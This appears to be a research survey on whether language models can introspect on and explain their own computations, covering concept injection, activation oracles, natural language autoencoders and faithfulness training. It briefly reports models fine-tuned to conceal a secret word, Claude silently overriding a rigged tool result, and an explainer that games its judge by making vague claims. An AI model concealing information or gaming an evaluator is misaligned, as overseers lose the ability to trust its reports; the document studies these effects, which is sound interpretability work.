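In one experiment, Ji-An and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They projected the model's activations onto a chosen direction and labelled each sentence by whether the result was high or low. After seeing labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences, apparently by monitoring its activations. But the labels also depended on the text. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before any layer has processed them, and it predicted the labels as well as the model did or better.

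The researchers also created an arbitrary direction by shuffling the labels used to find it. Position along this direction was just as much a property of the model's activations, but it no longer tracked the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label.

A second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, used prompts that contradicted what a model had learned, for example by stating that Rome is the capital of France. Llama 3 70B had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations represented the true answer and the false one. It was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier given only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. This shows that the task doesn't require privileged access, but it doesn't prove that the model relied on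 the input alone, because the classifier had more examples to learn from.

Lindsey found that Claude models represent aquariums more strongly when told to think about them while writing an unrelated sentence, but the prompt in that test names the target. Aoki and colleagues removed such clues from a related test of whether models can control their internal states. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and raise a score that the researchers computed from its activations using a secret rule. Four open models showed only small, inconsistent effects.

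### Mistaking a misleading prompt for an injection

Concept injection passes the input-only test because the text is the same with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are always true together, so a correct answer does not show which of the two the model detected.

They therefore added a third condition, in which they left the activations unchanged but began the prompt with a long series of statements such as "You are obsessed with [word]." The table shows how often three of their five models reported an injected thought when they had to choose between reporting one and reporting none.

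| Model | Nothing done (%) | Activations altered (%) | Misleading prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

Like Claude, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B raised few false alarms and detected some injections correctly, but they often mistook the misleading prompt for an injection. Only Qwen2.5 72B rarely made this mistake, and it never detected the real injections.

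The models might have chosen "injected thought" only because they had no better option, so the researchers also let them report a manipulated prompt. Llama 3.1 70B then performed near chance, and Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened, even though any misleading text was in plain view. Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better with different wording, reporting an injection in 40.2% of trials with one and 17.3% of trials with a misleading prompt. But it attributed 37.6% of the real injections to the prompt, so no single answer was trustworthy.

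### Does an explanation need a second-order state?

Singh and colleagues argue that passing this test would not show introspection in the strong sense. They require second-order computation, in which one internal state represents something about another. An ordinary computer program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every transformer layer uses earlier activations, so depending on them is not enough. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew too large could be very reliable without any second-order computation.

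They suggest three kinds of evidence for a real monitor, meaning a state that represents "my processing is abnormal". The state should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it, for example to express less confidence. It should also respond to an intervention even without the usual cue, a large activation, and should not respond to a large activation without an intervention.

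Other researchers define introspection more loosely. Binder and colleagues define it as access to facts about oneself that do not follow from the training data. Lindsey would call that self-modelling, and reserves "introspection" for access to current states. Lindsey prefers a definition by Song and collaborators, under which introspection must reveal internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

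Second-order computation is too strict a requirement for explanation. A fuel gauge reports the level in the tank without representing itself as a gauge. Similarly, if whatever made the shop assistant refuse also directly produced the words "because you threatened to dispute the payment", the explanation would be faithful. But the misleading prompts expose a fault that matters under any definition, because a report should not change with things other than the state it describes, just as a fuel gauge should not move when the engine is hot. Each direct link also covers only certain causes, and people often most need an explanation when the cause is unexpected.

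### How the reports arise

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. At the best settings tested, the model detected about 39% of them with no false alarms. "Gate" features in later layers make the model answer "No" by default. An injection activates some of a very large number of "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, each sensitive to changes in a particular direction. These suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

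Resetting the main gates to their values from a run without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed values into runs without an injection made the model claim to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates had less effect on how often the model named the concept correctly when forced to guess, reducing the rate from 57.7% to 46.2%. Noticing an injection and identifying the concept therefore seem to rely on largely separate mechanisms.

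The injections in these experiments might simply push a model towards answering "yes". Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions in Opus 4.1, but Macar and colleagues cite a test of Mistral 22B in which injections had a similar effect on questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. In Gemma, a single "yes" direction cannot fully explain detection, because a vector and its exact opposite could not then both trigger it. Both did so for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

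Training as an assistant seems to give models the ability to tell whether an injection has occurred. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 42% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Assistant training can also hide the ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals raised detection of weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Low scores may therefore partly reflect a trained habit of denying inner states.

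In September 2026, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* examined individual attention heads. The model saw ten numbered words, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the word's number or "none", and only the first token of its answer counted. The researchers repeated the task with letters and number words as labels, and with the labels shuffled. The table gives averages over all six versions.

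| Model | Right position after an injection (%) | "None" without an injection (%) | "None" after an injection (%) | "None" after an injection, with gate heads reset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5 | 89.4 | 37.7 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 62.8 | 25.3 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0 | 87.8 | 23.8 | 80.7 |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tested each model on the concepts it had located best in a preliminary test.

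The last column shows the effect of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, which influence whether the model reports a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it names. To separate the two roles, the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from a run with one word altered and the router heads' outputs from a run with a different word altered, and copied both into a run with no injection. The models named the router heads' word in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' word in only 3–5%.

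The study also addresses the objection that models detect only that something is unusual. Injecting random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors did not make the models report a position more often than no injection did. The models also rarely reported the position of a concept's name when it appeared in the list as ordinary text. The first result is evidence that the models do not respond to just any large disturbance. The second is a weaker answer to Singh and colleagues, since one odd word in a list is much less disruptive than an instruction to be obsessed with something.

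Other evidence suggests that selectivity for concepts is not general. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used a vector to alter OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences, then asked the model which one it was. At the best setting, the model was right 89.6% of the time even before it was trained as an assistant. Half of the vectors were random, so even if the model located all the others, it must have located at least 79% of the random ones. It may have been able to locate random vectors because Rubin and colleagues altered every word of the sentence rather than a single word.

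The researchers also show that the task is easier than it sounds. Early in training, a simple probe on the model's activations found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The architecture alone therefore carries traces of a large disturbance forward to later words. A model that learns to report such an obvious trace need not have access to the subtler states behind an ordinary decision. The trained model's accuracy also fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

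### Noticing a state is not knowing what it caused

These experiments show that some models have narrow access to their internal states. They can report that a strong, artificial change has occurred, and sometimes where it was or what it represented. The reports depend causally on the altered activations, so they are partly grounded in the model's internal state, but they may still misdescribe what happened.

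In one experiment, Lindsey came closer to asking a model about the cause of its action. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the vector for "bread" before the forced reply, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have this effect. The model was therefore using its earlier activations, as well as the text of the conversation, to judge whether it had meant the word.

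The model's conclusion was still false, because Lindsey had written the word and the injected state played no part in producing it. The model found a state that matched the reply and treated it as the cause.

An assistant that could observe its own states might make the same mistake. Suppose it detects a state for "hostile customer" after refusing a refund. That state might have caused the refusal, or it might just have been present when the 30-day rule caused it. To tell which, the assistant would need to know whether it would still have refused without that state. It can't learn this just by detecting the state, but an engineer can find out by changing the activations and rerunning the conversation.

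## Can models be trained to report the causes of their outputs?

Training can make a language model much better at predicting how its answer would change if someone altered the prompt or an activation. Training helps less with open questions, where the model has to name a cause without being given candidates, and the improvement often doesn't carry over to new kinds of cause.

The correct answers for this training come from experiments. For example, researchers can answer the question "Would you have refused without the threat?" by rerunning the shop assistant's conversation with the threat removed. Thousands of such results can serve as training examples.

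### Learning from experiments on a frozen copy

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, start with two copies of one model. They freeze the first copy, the target, so that its behaviour cannot change. They then fine-tune the second copy, the explainer, to answer three kinds of question about the target:

- **What does a feature represent?** The explainer receives a direction in the target's activations and describes the text that activates it, such as "city names".
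- **What would patching an activation do?** The explainer receives an activation from the target's run on "Rome is the capital of". It predicts what the target would answer if a researcher copied that activation into the run on "Paris is the capital of".
- **What would removing part of the input do?** The target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer predicts the answer without the hint.

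The researchers pass an activation to the explainer by inserting it where a word's embedding normally goes. For patching and hints, a prediction counts as fully correct only if it is right about both whether the answer changes and what the new answer is. The table shows results with Qwen3-8B as the target.

| Explainer | Patching, fully correct (%) | Removing the hint, fully correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
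| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

When Llama was the target, its predictions were better than Qwen's, by 48.6% to 41.7% on patching and 63.8% to 56.7% on hints, so Qwen is not simply the better explainer.

A model also needs fewer examples to learn to describe its own features than another model needs to learn to describe them. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama's descriptions of its own features reached 71% of their final score, while Qwen's descriptions of Llama's features reached 35%. With that little data, Llama did about as well as a simple baseline that had all the training data and copied the description of the most similar known feature. Needing fewer examples could help a lot, because descriptions take a lot of work to produce by other means.

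### Shared representations or privileged access?

Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of privileged access. But their comparison of explainers suggests that the advantage comes from having activations similar to the target's, which a different model can also have. The target in the next table is Llama 3.1 8B. The third column gives an AI judge's score out of 100 for descriptions of features. The last column shows how well descriptions of whole activation vectors predict the target's activity, where 100 is a perfect correlation.

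| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations (%) | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.6 | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.3 | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a map between the two models | 21.5 | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The older Llama 3 8B explained the target as well as a copy of the target did. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on features, while a copy of the target scored 43.5. These results match what Song and colleagues found for judgements of grammar. If a closely related model can explain the target as well as the copy can, the copy does not have privileged access in the strict sense.

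The patching results also depend less on reading activations than they seem to. When the researchers trained Qwen without showing it the activation, its accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, which is still higher than Llama's score with the activation. Most of Qwen's success must therefore have come from the prompt and what it had learned about the target's behaviour.

An explainer that is a copy of the target could predict the effect of removing a hint even more simply, by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. Its answer would usually match the one the target gives without the hint. This would be the kind of self-simulation that Binder and colleagues suggest, not a memory of what caused the first answer.

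Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. Fine-tuning changes the explainer while the target stays fixed, so the explainer describes the model as it was before fine-tuning. Developers who wanted to deploy the trained copy would have to rerun the experiments on it.

### Errors in the training answers

An explainer can also inherit mistakes from the method that supplies its training answers. An automated process wrote the feature descriptions, and it described a feature for phrases like "rather than" as one for technical and computational terms. The trained explainer correctly described it as a feature for comparisons and contrasts. When a person checked 100 of the explainer's descriptions that the AI judge had scored zero, about 44% of the failures were due to poor original labels and about 27% were due to ordinary explainer errors.

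The explainer's descriptions also predicted the features' activity slightly better than the original labels, scoring 45.1 against 43.3. An explainer can improve on its training labels when their mistakes are random and cancel out, but not when the mistakes are consistent. These labels describe what activates a feature, not what the feature does to the output, so an explainer trained on them learns nothing about effects. The patching and hint answers avoid this problem because they come from interventions, although each is certain only for the specific change the researchers made.

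### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer any question about an activation. An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target that reads the target's activations alongside ordinary text. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and one placeholder token for each activation. At each placeholder, the researchers change the oracle's own activation h early in the network:

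h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here v is the target's activation, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate; yes-or-no questions about a text; and requests for up to 20 tokens just before or after the text that the activations came from. None of the answers comes from an intervention, so the training rewards an oracle for identifying what an activation represents, not what it causes.

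The researchers tested whether the oracles could uncover information that models had learned but not stated. One set of models, based on Gemma 2 9B, hints at a secret word but never says it. The oracle had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, the researchers taught models facts about fictional people, then gave those models only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered questions about that person correctly about 14% of the time. The oracles often gave wrong answers with no sign of doubt, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

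*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another difficulty, text inversion, in which an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, as any reader could. The secret-word test largely avoids the problem because the word never appears in the text. The paper also criticises the training data, and proposes using better conversations and using activations from several layers and positions.

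### Natural language autoencoders

Someone has to supply the right answers for an Activation Oracle's training. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, need no such answers during their main training. Like a sparse autoencoder, this system compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a passage of English. It has two parts, both made from copies of the target:

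1. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
3. The researchers compute the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns to reduce it, and the verbaliser receives a higher reward when it is smaller.

The systems for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations, meaning their squared error was 20–40% of the squared error from always guessing the average activation.

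This objective does not require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text that still allowed good reconstruction. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise the verbaliser for departing too far from that style.

Researchers can test a description of a model's activation by editing it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and reconstructed activations from both versions. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

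A second experiment makes it less likely that the edit just promotes a particular word. The prompt asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

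In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that these experiments support a weaker conclusion than Anthropic's. Anthropic takes the second experiment as evidence that the description captured a belief about rewards. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may act like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. If so, the experiment shows that some state affects the choice, but that state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain output.

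Their broader objection is to the training signal. A description can contain enough information to recover an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as "the passenger in seat 14C" can identify a man without explaining why he is flying.

Descriptions can nevertheless suggest causes for researchers to test. In one case, Claude used a tool rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then reused it, and an attribution graph supported this account. In another test, AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could find out why a model misbehaved without seeing its training data.

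### False statements in the descriptions

The descriptions contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specific details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked Anthropic's released systems for four open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in the systems' descriptions. Yet an AI judge that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. When the researchers trained new systems on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

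One example shows how a false claim can still carry information. In the source text, the performer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives it as "Kristopher Ellis" in one place and suggests "Scott Gellell" in another. Both names are wrong, but the description is right that the text gives someone's real name, which may be enough to help the reconstructor. A claim that the text does not support could also be true of the model's internal state, so these figures do not measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model.

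Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. This limited the growth in unsupported claims and kept much of the improvement in usefulness.

A more direct remedy is to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, using an AI judge to check the claims. Applying the reward throughout training made false claims less common but the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary system invented links to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The system with the extra reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for a short final phase made claims more accurate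 with little increase in vagueness.

### Do activation readers help find causes?

A description can be accurate without revealing why the model behaved as it did. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested for this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) using CHIVE, a system that finds surprising behaviour in a model's answers to many prompts, then edits the prompts to look for the cause.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The error was caused by the misleading names of the program's two parameters, "max" and "min". After CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

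The researchers turned such results into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. AI agents judged whether each claim was true, either from the conversation alone or with help from Activation Oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the three tools improved the agents' predictions. This held for two target models and for agents based on models from three companies. The tools sometimes revealed useful information, but they misled the agents about as often.

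The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them, so the agents had to guess the connection. For true claims, the descriptions from natural language autoencoders explicitly identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour only 0.6% of the time.

Bazzani and Mossing found something similar with a version of the hint test. They prompted Qwen3-8B with 30 questions that had a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, an AI judge read a description of its activation at the final square and estimated whether the square had caused the mistake. The researchers already knew whether it had, because they had also run the question without the square. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes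 to the system helped.

They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. This is plausible because an activation records a single run, and the claim that the square caused the mistake compares two runs. If the information is missing from the activation, training a better reader would not recover it.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

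Another approach trains the model's own written reasoning. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets a reader predict how the model would answer a related question. The basic version plants a cue in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, and has five steps:

1. The model answers a question with the cue and again without it.
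2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning that the first model wrote with the cue present, and predicts its answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning becomes a good example.
4. If it is wrong, the first model tries up to ten times to rewrite the reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the good examples more likely and the failed ones less likely.

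In one case, a user described eating her husband's last doughnut and asked whether this was morally unacceptable, adding that she thought it wasn't. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and answered no. When the prompt left out her opinion, the model answered yes. After training, it still answered no when given her opinion, but wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it was adjusting its response to match her view. The training method rewards the model for admitting what influenced it, whether the influence was good or bad.

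Hase and Potts score the reasoning by combining two rates:

score = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies, and the false-alarm rate is how often it detects an influence that was not there. If the reasoning attributed every answer to the cue, recall would be perfect but the score would be 0. Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%, so the model had not just learned to mention every cue.

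When the researchers used more ordinary variations, such as replacing "most" with "least" in a question, training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about two percentage points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from more informative reasoning.

### The risk of pleasing the reader

A reward that depends on a reader can favour explanations that satisfy the reader over true ones. Hase and Potts reduce this risk by checking the simulator's prediction against the model's real answer, so an explanation is not rewarded just for sounding good. But the check covers only that prediction, so the rest of the reasoning can still be false. A rewritten passage may also succeed because of a sentence that was added because it helps the simulator.

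The reward also depends on which questions the trainers ask. In the earlier shop example, citing the 30-day rule let a reader predict 90 of 100 decisions correctly, even though the assistant also refused anyone who made a threat. Training on those 100 requests would give that incomplete explanation most of the possible reward. If none of the requests contained a threat, the explanation would get the full reward.

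Bazzani and Mossing's system failed in a similar way, producing vague descriptions when a judge assessed their factual accuracy. The judge had instructions to give little credit to vague statements, but the system still learned to make safer claims.

### Does the training carry over?

What models learn carries over to some new cases. Natural language autoencoders can often describe the activations of fine-tuned copies of the model they were trained on. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them unchanged to models that conceal a secret word, and the descriptions contained the word at 14–27% of token positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) recovered the word for most of its test models from the difference between the activations of the original and the fine-tuned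 copy. Both tests involve finding a hidden concept, which is easier than finding the cause of a particular answer.

Hase and Potts's training also worked for cues that were not in the training data. When they trained a smaller model on one set of questions, its score rose by 28 to 47 points on three other sets. But training had much less effect on cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. The score rose only from 53 to 57 for those cues, compared with 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer. The researchers also saw no transfer between planted cues and ordinary variations of a question.

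More varied training data seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to train models to say whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The trained models improved on conversations from a new source and on the hint test, which they had not been trained on. Training models to write open explanations of their behaviour gave weaker, mixed results. Writing open explanations is the more useful skill, because an engineer who already suspects a particular cause can test it with an experiment.

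Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results for cues against an answer fit this pattern, although Lindsey was not writing about self-explanation. An assistant might learn to admit when a user's opinion swayed it, but still cite the 30-day rule after a threat. Developers could check this by leaving threats out of the training and then testing whether the assistant mentions them.

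## Can a system's explanation and its behaviour be made to share a cause?

In small systems, researchers have made the same internal information drive both a system's behaviour and its reports about itself. In language models, some reports and choices appear to depend on the same weights, but the best current test distinguishes groups of models better than individual ones.

Rewarding correct explanations, as in the previous section, doesn't determine what produces them. The shop assistant could learn to mention threats through a process unrelated to how it decides on refunds. The methods below try to give the explanation and the decision a shared cause, or to check whether they have one.

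### A correct report that does nothing

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, studied an agent that learns by trial and error to earn rewards. At each step t, the agent updates its memory m with a new observation x, then uses the updated memory to choose an action. An extra network, the decoder, translates the memory into a readable message z, such as "The gavagai is in the red room", where the "gavagai" is a duck tagged with that nonsense word.

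Even if the decoder were right every time, its message would have no effect on the agent's actions. Its accuracy shows that the memory contains the duck's location, but the agent might not use that information.

The obvious repair is to feed the message back to the agent as an extra input:

mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₜ)

This allows the message to affect behaviour, but gives the agent little reason to use it. The message came from mₜ, so it contains nothing that the memory lacks, and f can ignore it without losing any information.

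Roy and colleagues' solution, causal self-talk, is to wipe the memory during training but keep the message:

mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, m₀)

Here m₀ is the memory from the start of the episode. An agent that has lost its memory of the gavagai can find the duck quickly only by using its own message. The general method can go back to any earlier memory, but the experiments always went back to m₀.

The researchers tried three ways of training the agent to use the message.

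| Variant | What happens after the reset | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The agent carries on acting with only the message and new observations | Success at the task |
| Memory reconstruction | The reset is simulated on recorded experience | A rebuilt memory close to the original one |
| Policy distillation | The reset is simulated on recorded experience | The same action probabilities as without the reset |

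### Finding the right duck

The test takes place in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each with a duck. The ducks look identical, but each has one of four nonsense tags, which the agent can read only by entering the room and looking at the duck. The agent starts in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai", and earns a reward if it touches the right duck. It then returns to the central room for a new instruction. There is a 10% chance that the tags are shuffled before each new trial, so a good agent has to remember where they are and update its memory when they move.

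Some agents produced a list of where all four tags were, and others a sentence about the duck they were looking for. The researchers trained the messages on the true locations, which the simulator supplied. They then measured two things:

- **Correlational faithfulness** is how well the message predicts which room the agent visits next.
- **Causal faithfulness** is how often the agent goes to a randomly chosen room after the researchers insert a message saying that the duck is there.

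Correlational faithfulness is close to accuracy. Causal faithfulness tests the link from the report to behaviour, whereas grounding is about the link from the internal state to the report.

When the messages were lists, agents trained by causal self-talk had about the same correlational faithfulness as those with ordinary decoders. The ordinary decoder had no causal faithfulness, as its design guarantees, and feeding the message back raised causal faithfulness only slightly above chance. All three variants of causal self-talk raised it substantially without clearly reducing reward. They worked less well when the messages were sentences. The reinforcement learning variant then gave the best results and policy distillation gave moderate ones, while memory reconstruction either disrupted learning or had little effect.

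The messages also worked as controls. When the researchers shuffled the tags before every trial and inserted the correct locations, the agents could use those locations to find the ducks.

An inserted message took effect only when the researchers also reset the agent's memory. The experiment therefore shows that the message can guide an agent that remembers nothing else, but not that it guides the agent in normal operation, when the memory is intact and may still make the message redundant. Because the memory is reset to its starting state, the message also has to contain everything relevant to behaviour, which is feasible for four ducks but not for most tasks.

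Roy and colleagues add that reinforcement learning may have done so well because accurate messages help the agent earn rewards in this task, and that this will not always be true. The messages also cover only beliefs about the world. "The gavagai is in the red room" only partly answers "Why did you go there?" because it leaves out the agent's goal.

### Making a language model answer from its own notes

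A similar idea works for written reasoning. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write a chain of thought of limited length, then answer from that text without seeing the question. Accuracy rose from 19.6% to 57.1% on school mathematics problems and from 36.1% to 79.9% on science questions. On average, the model scored only 3 to 4 percentage points below a version without the restriction. Corrupting the reasoning also harmed its answers more than those of the unrestricted version, which suggests that they depended more on the reasoning. Other models could use the reasoning too, so it probably wasn't in a code that only the trained model could use.

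This design ensures that the written reasons affect the answer, but they may be incomplete. Suppose the shop assistant writes a note about each request, and a second step decides on the refund from the note alone. Two customers ask for refunds on day 41. For the polite one, the assistant writes "small delay, make an exception", and for the one who threatens to dispute the payment, it writes "outside the 30-day window". The second note causes the refusal but leaves out the threat that led the assistant to write it.

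Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a link between explanations and behaviour can also arise without a bottleneck. They trained Qwen3-8B on correct explanations of how the original model's answers would change if a cue, such as a hint, were removed. They also penalised changes in the model's behaviour. Its behaviour still changed somewhat, so some explanations that were correct for the original model were wrong for the trained one. In these cases, the trained model's explanations matched its own new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own.

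The link extended to behaviour that the training explanations had not covered. The researchers taught a model answers to nonsense questions without any explanations, and it then correctly described the effect of a hint for 90.5% of the questions.

For the hint task, Guo and colleagues also copied activations between prompts at many positions and measured the effects on the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected in any model, because both prompts contain the same question and a change to it can affect everything that follows. The difference between the two models is therefore more informative than the 0.89 alone.

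Self-simulation could account for much of this, as it could for the explainers in the previous section, because a model that answers the question again without the hint will automatically describe its current behaviour.

### Stating preferences learnt from choices

Researchers can test whether a model can report something it has never read or written by giving it preferences only through examples of choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth who is buying a flat, and gave each random weights from −100 to 100 for five attributes of the options. Each character picks the option with the higher weighted total.

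Suppose Macbeth's weights include +60 for ceiling height and −80 for noise, and the two flats differ only in these. On a scale from 0 to 1, flat A scores 0.5 for ceiling height and 0.2 for noise, and flat B scores 0.9 and 0.7. The totals are 30 − 16 = 14 for A and 54 − 56 = −2 for B, so Macbeth picks A.

The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then used each model's later choices to estimate the weights it had learnt, and separately asked the model to state them. For GPT-4o, the stated and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54. Common sense can't explain this correlation, because the weights were random and the original GPT-4o's guesses had a correlation of only 0.10 with them. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation to 0.74 for the other half. It also raised the correlation from 0.46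 to 0.71 for preferences that the researchers had not taught GPT-4o.

Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. Two of them, Morris and Plunkett, have since described the main alternative in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (2025). An intervention can change a report without going through the state that the report describes. Training on Macbeth's choices might create both a preference for high ceilings and a separate tendency to say that Macbeth likes high ceilings. The report would be accurate but ungrounded, and might become false if the preference later changed.

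### How reports catch up with choices

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models so that they could look for the difference inside the network. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to each layer while the original weights stay fixed. The training included choices but no reports.

In Qwen3-32B, the ability to report appeared much later than the ability to choose.

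| Correlation | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights shown in choices, with the character's true weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Weights stated in reports, with those shown in choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The second row shows what Atkinson and colleagues call faithfulness and this report calls accuracy. Smaller Qwen3 models learnt to choose about as well but never became good at reporting. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has fully explained why.

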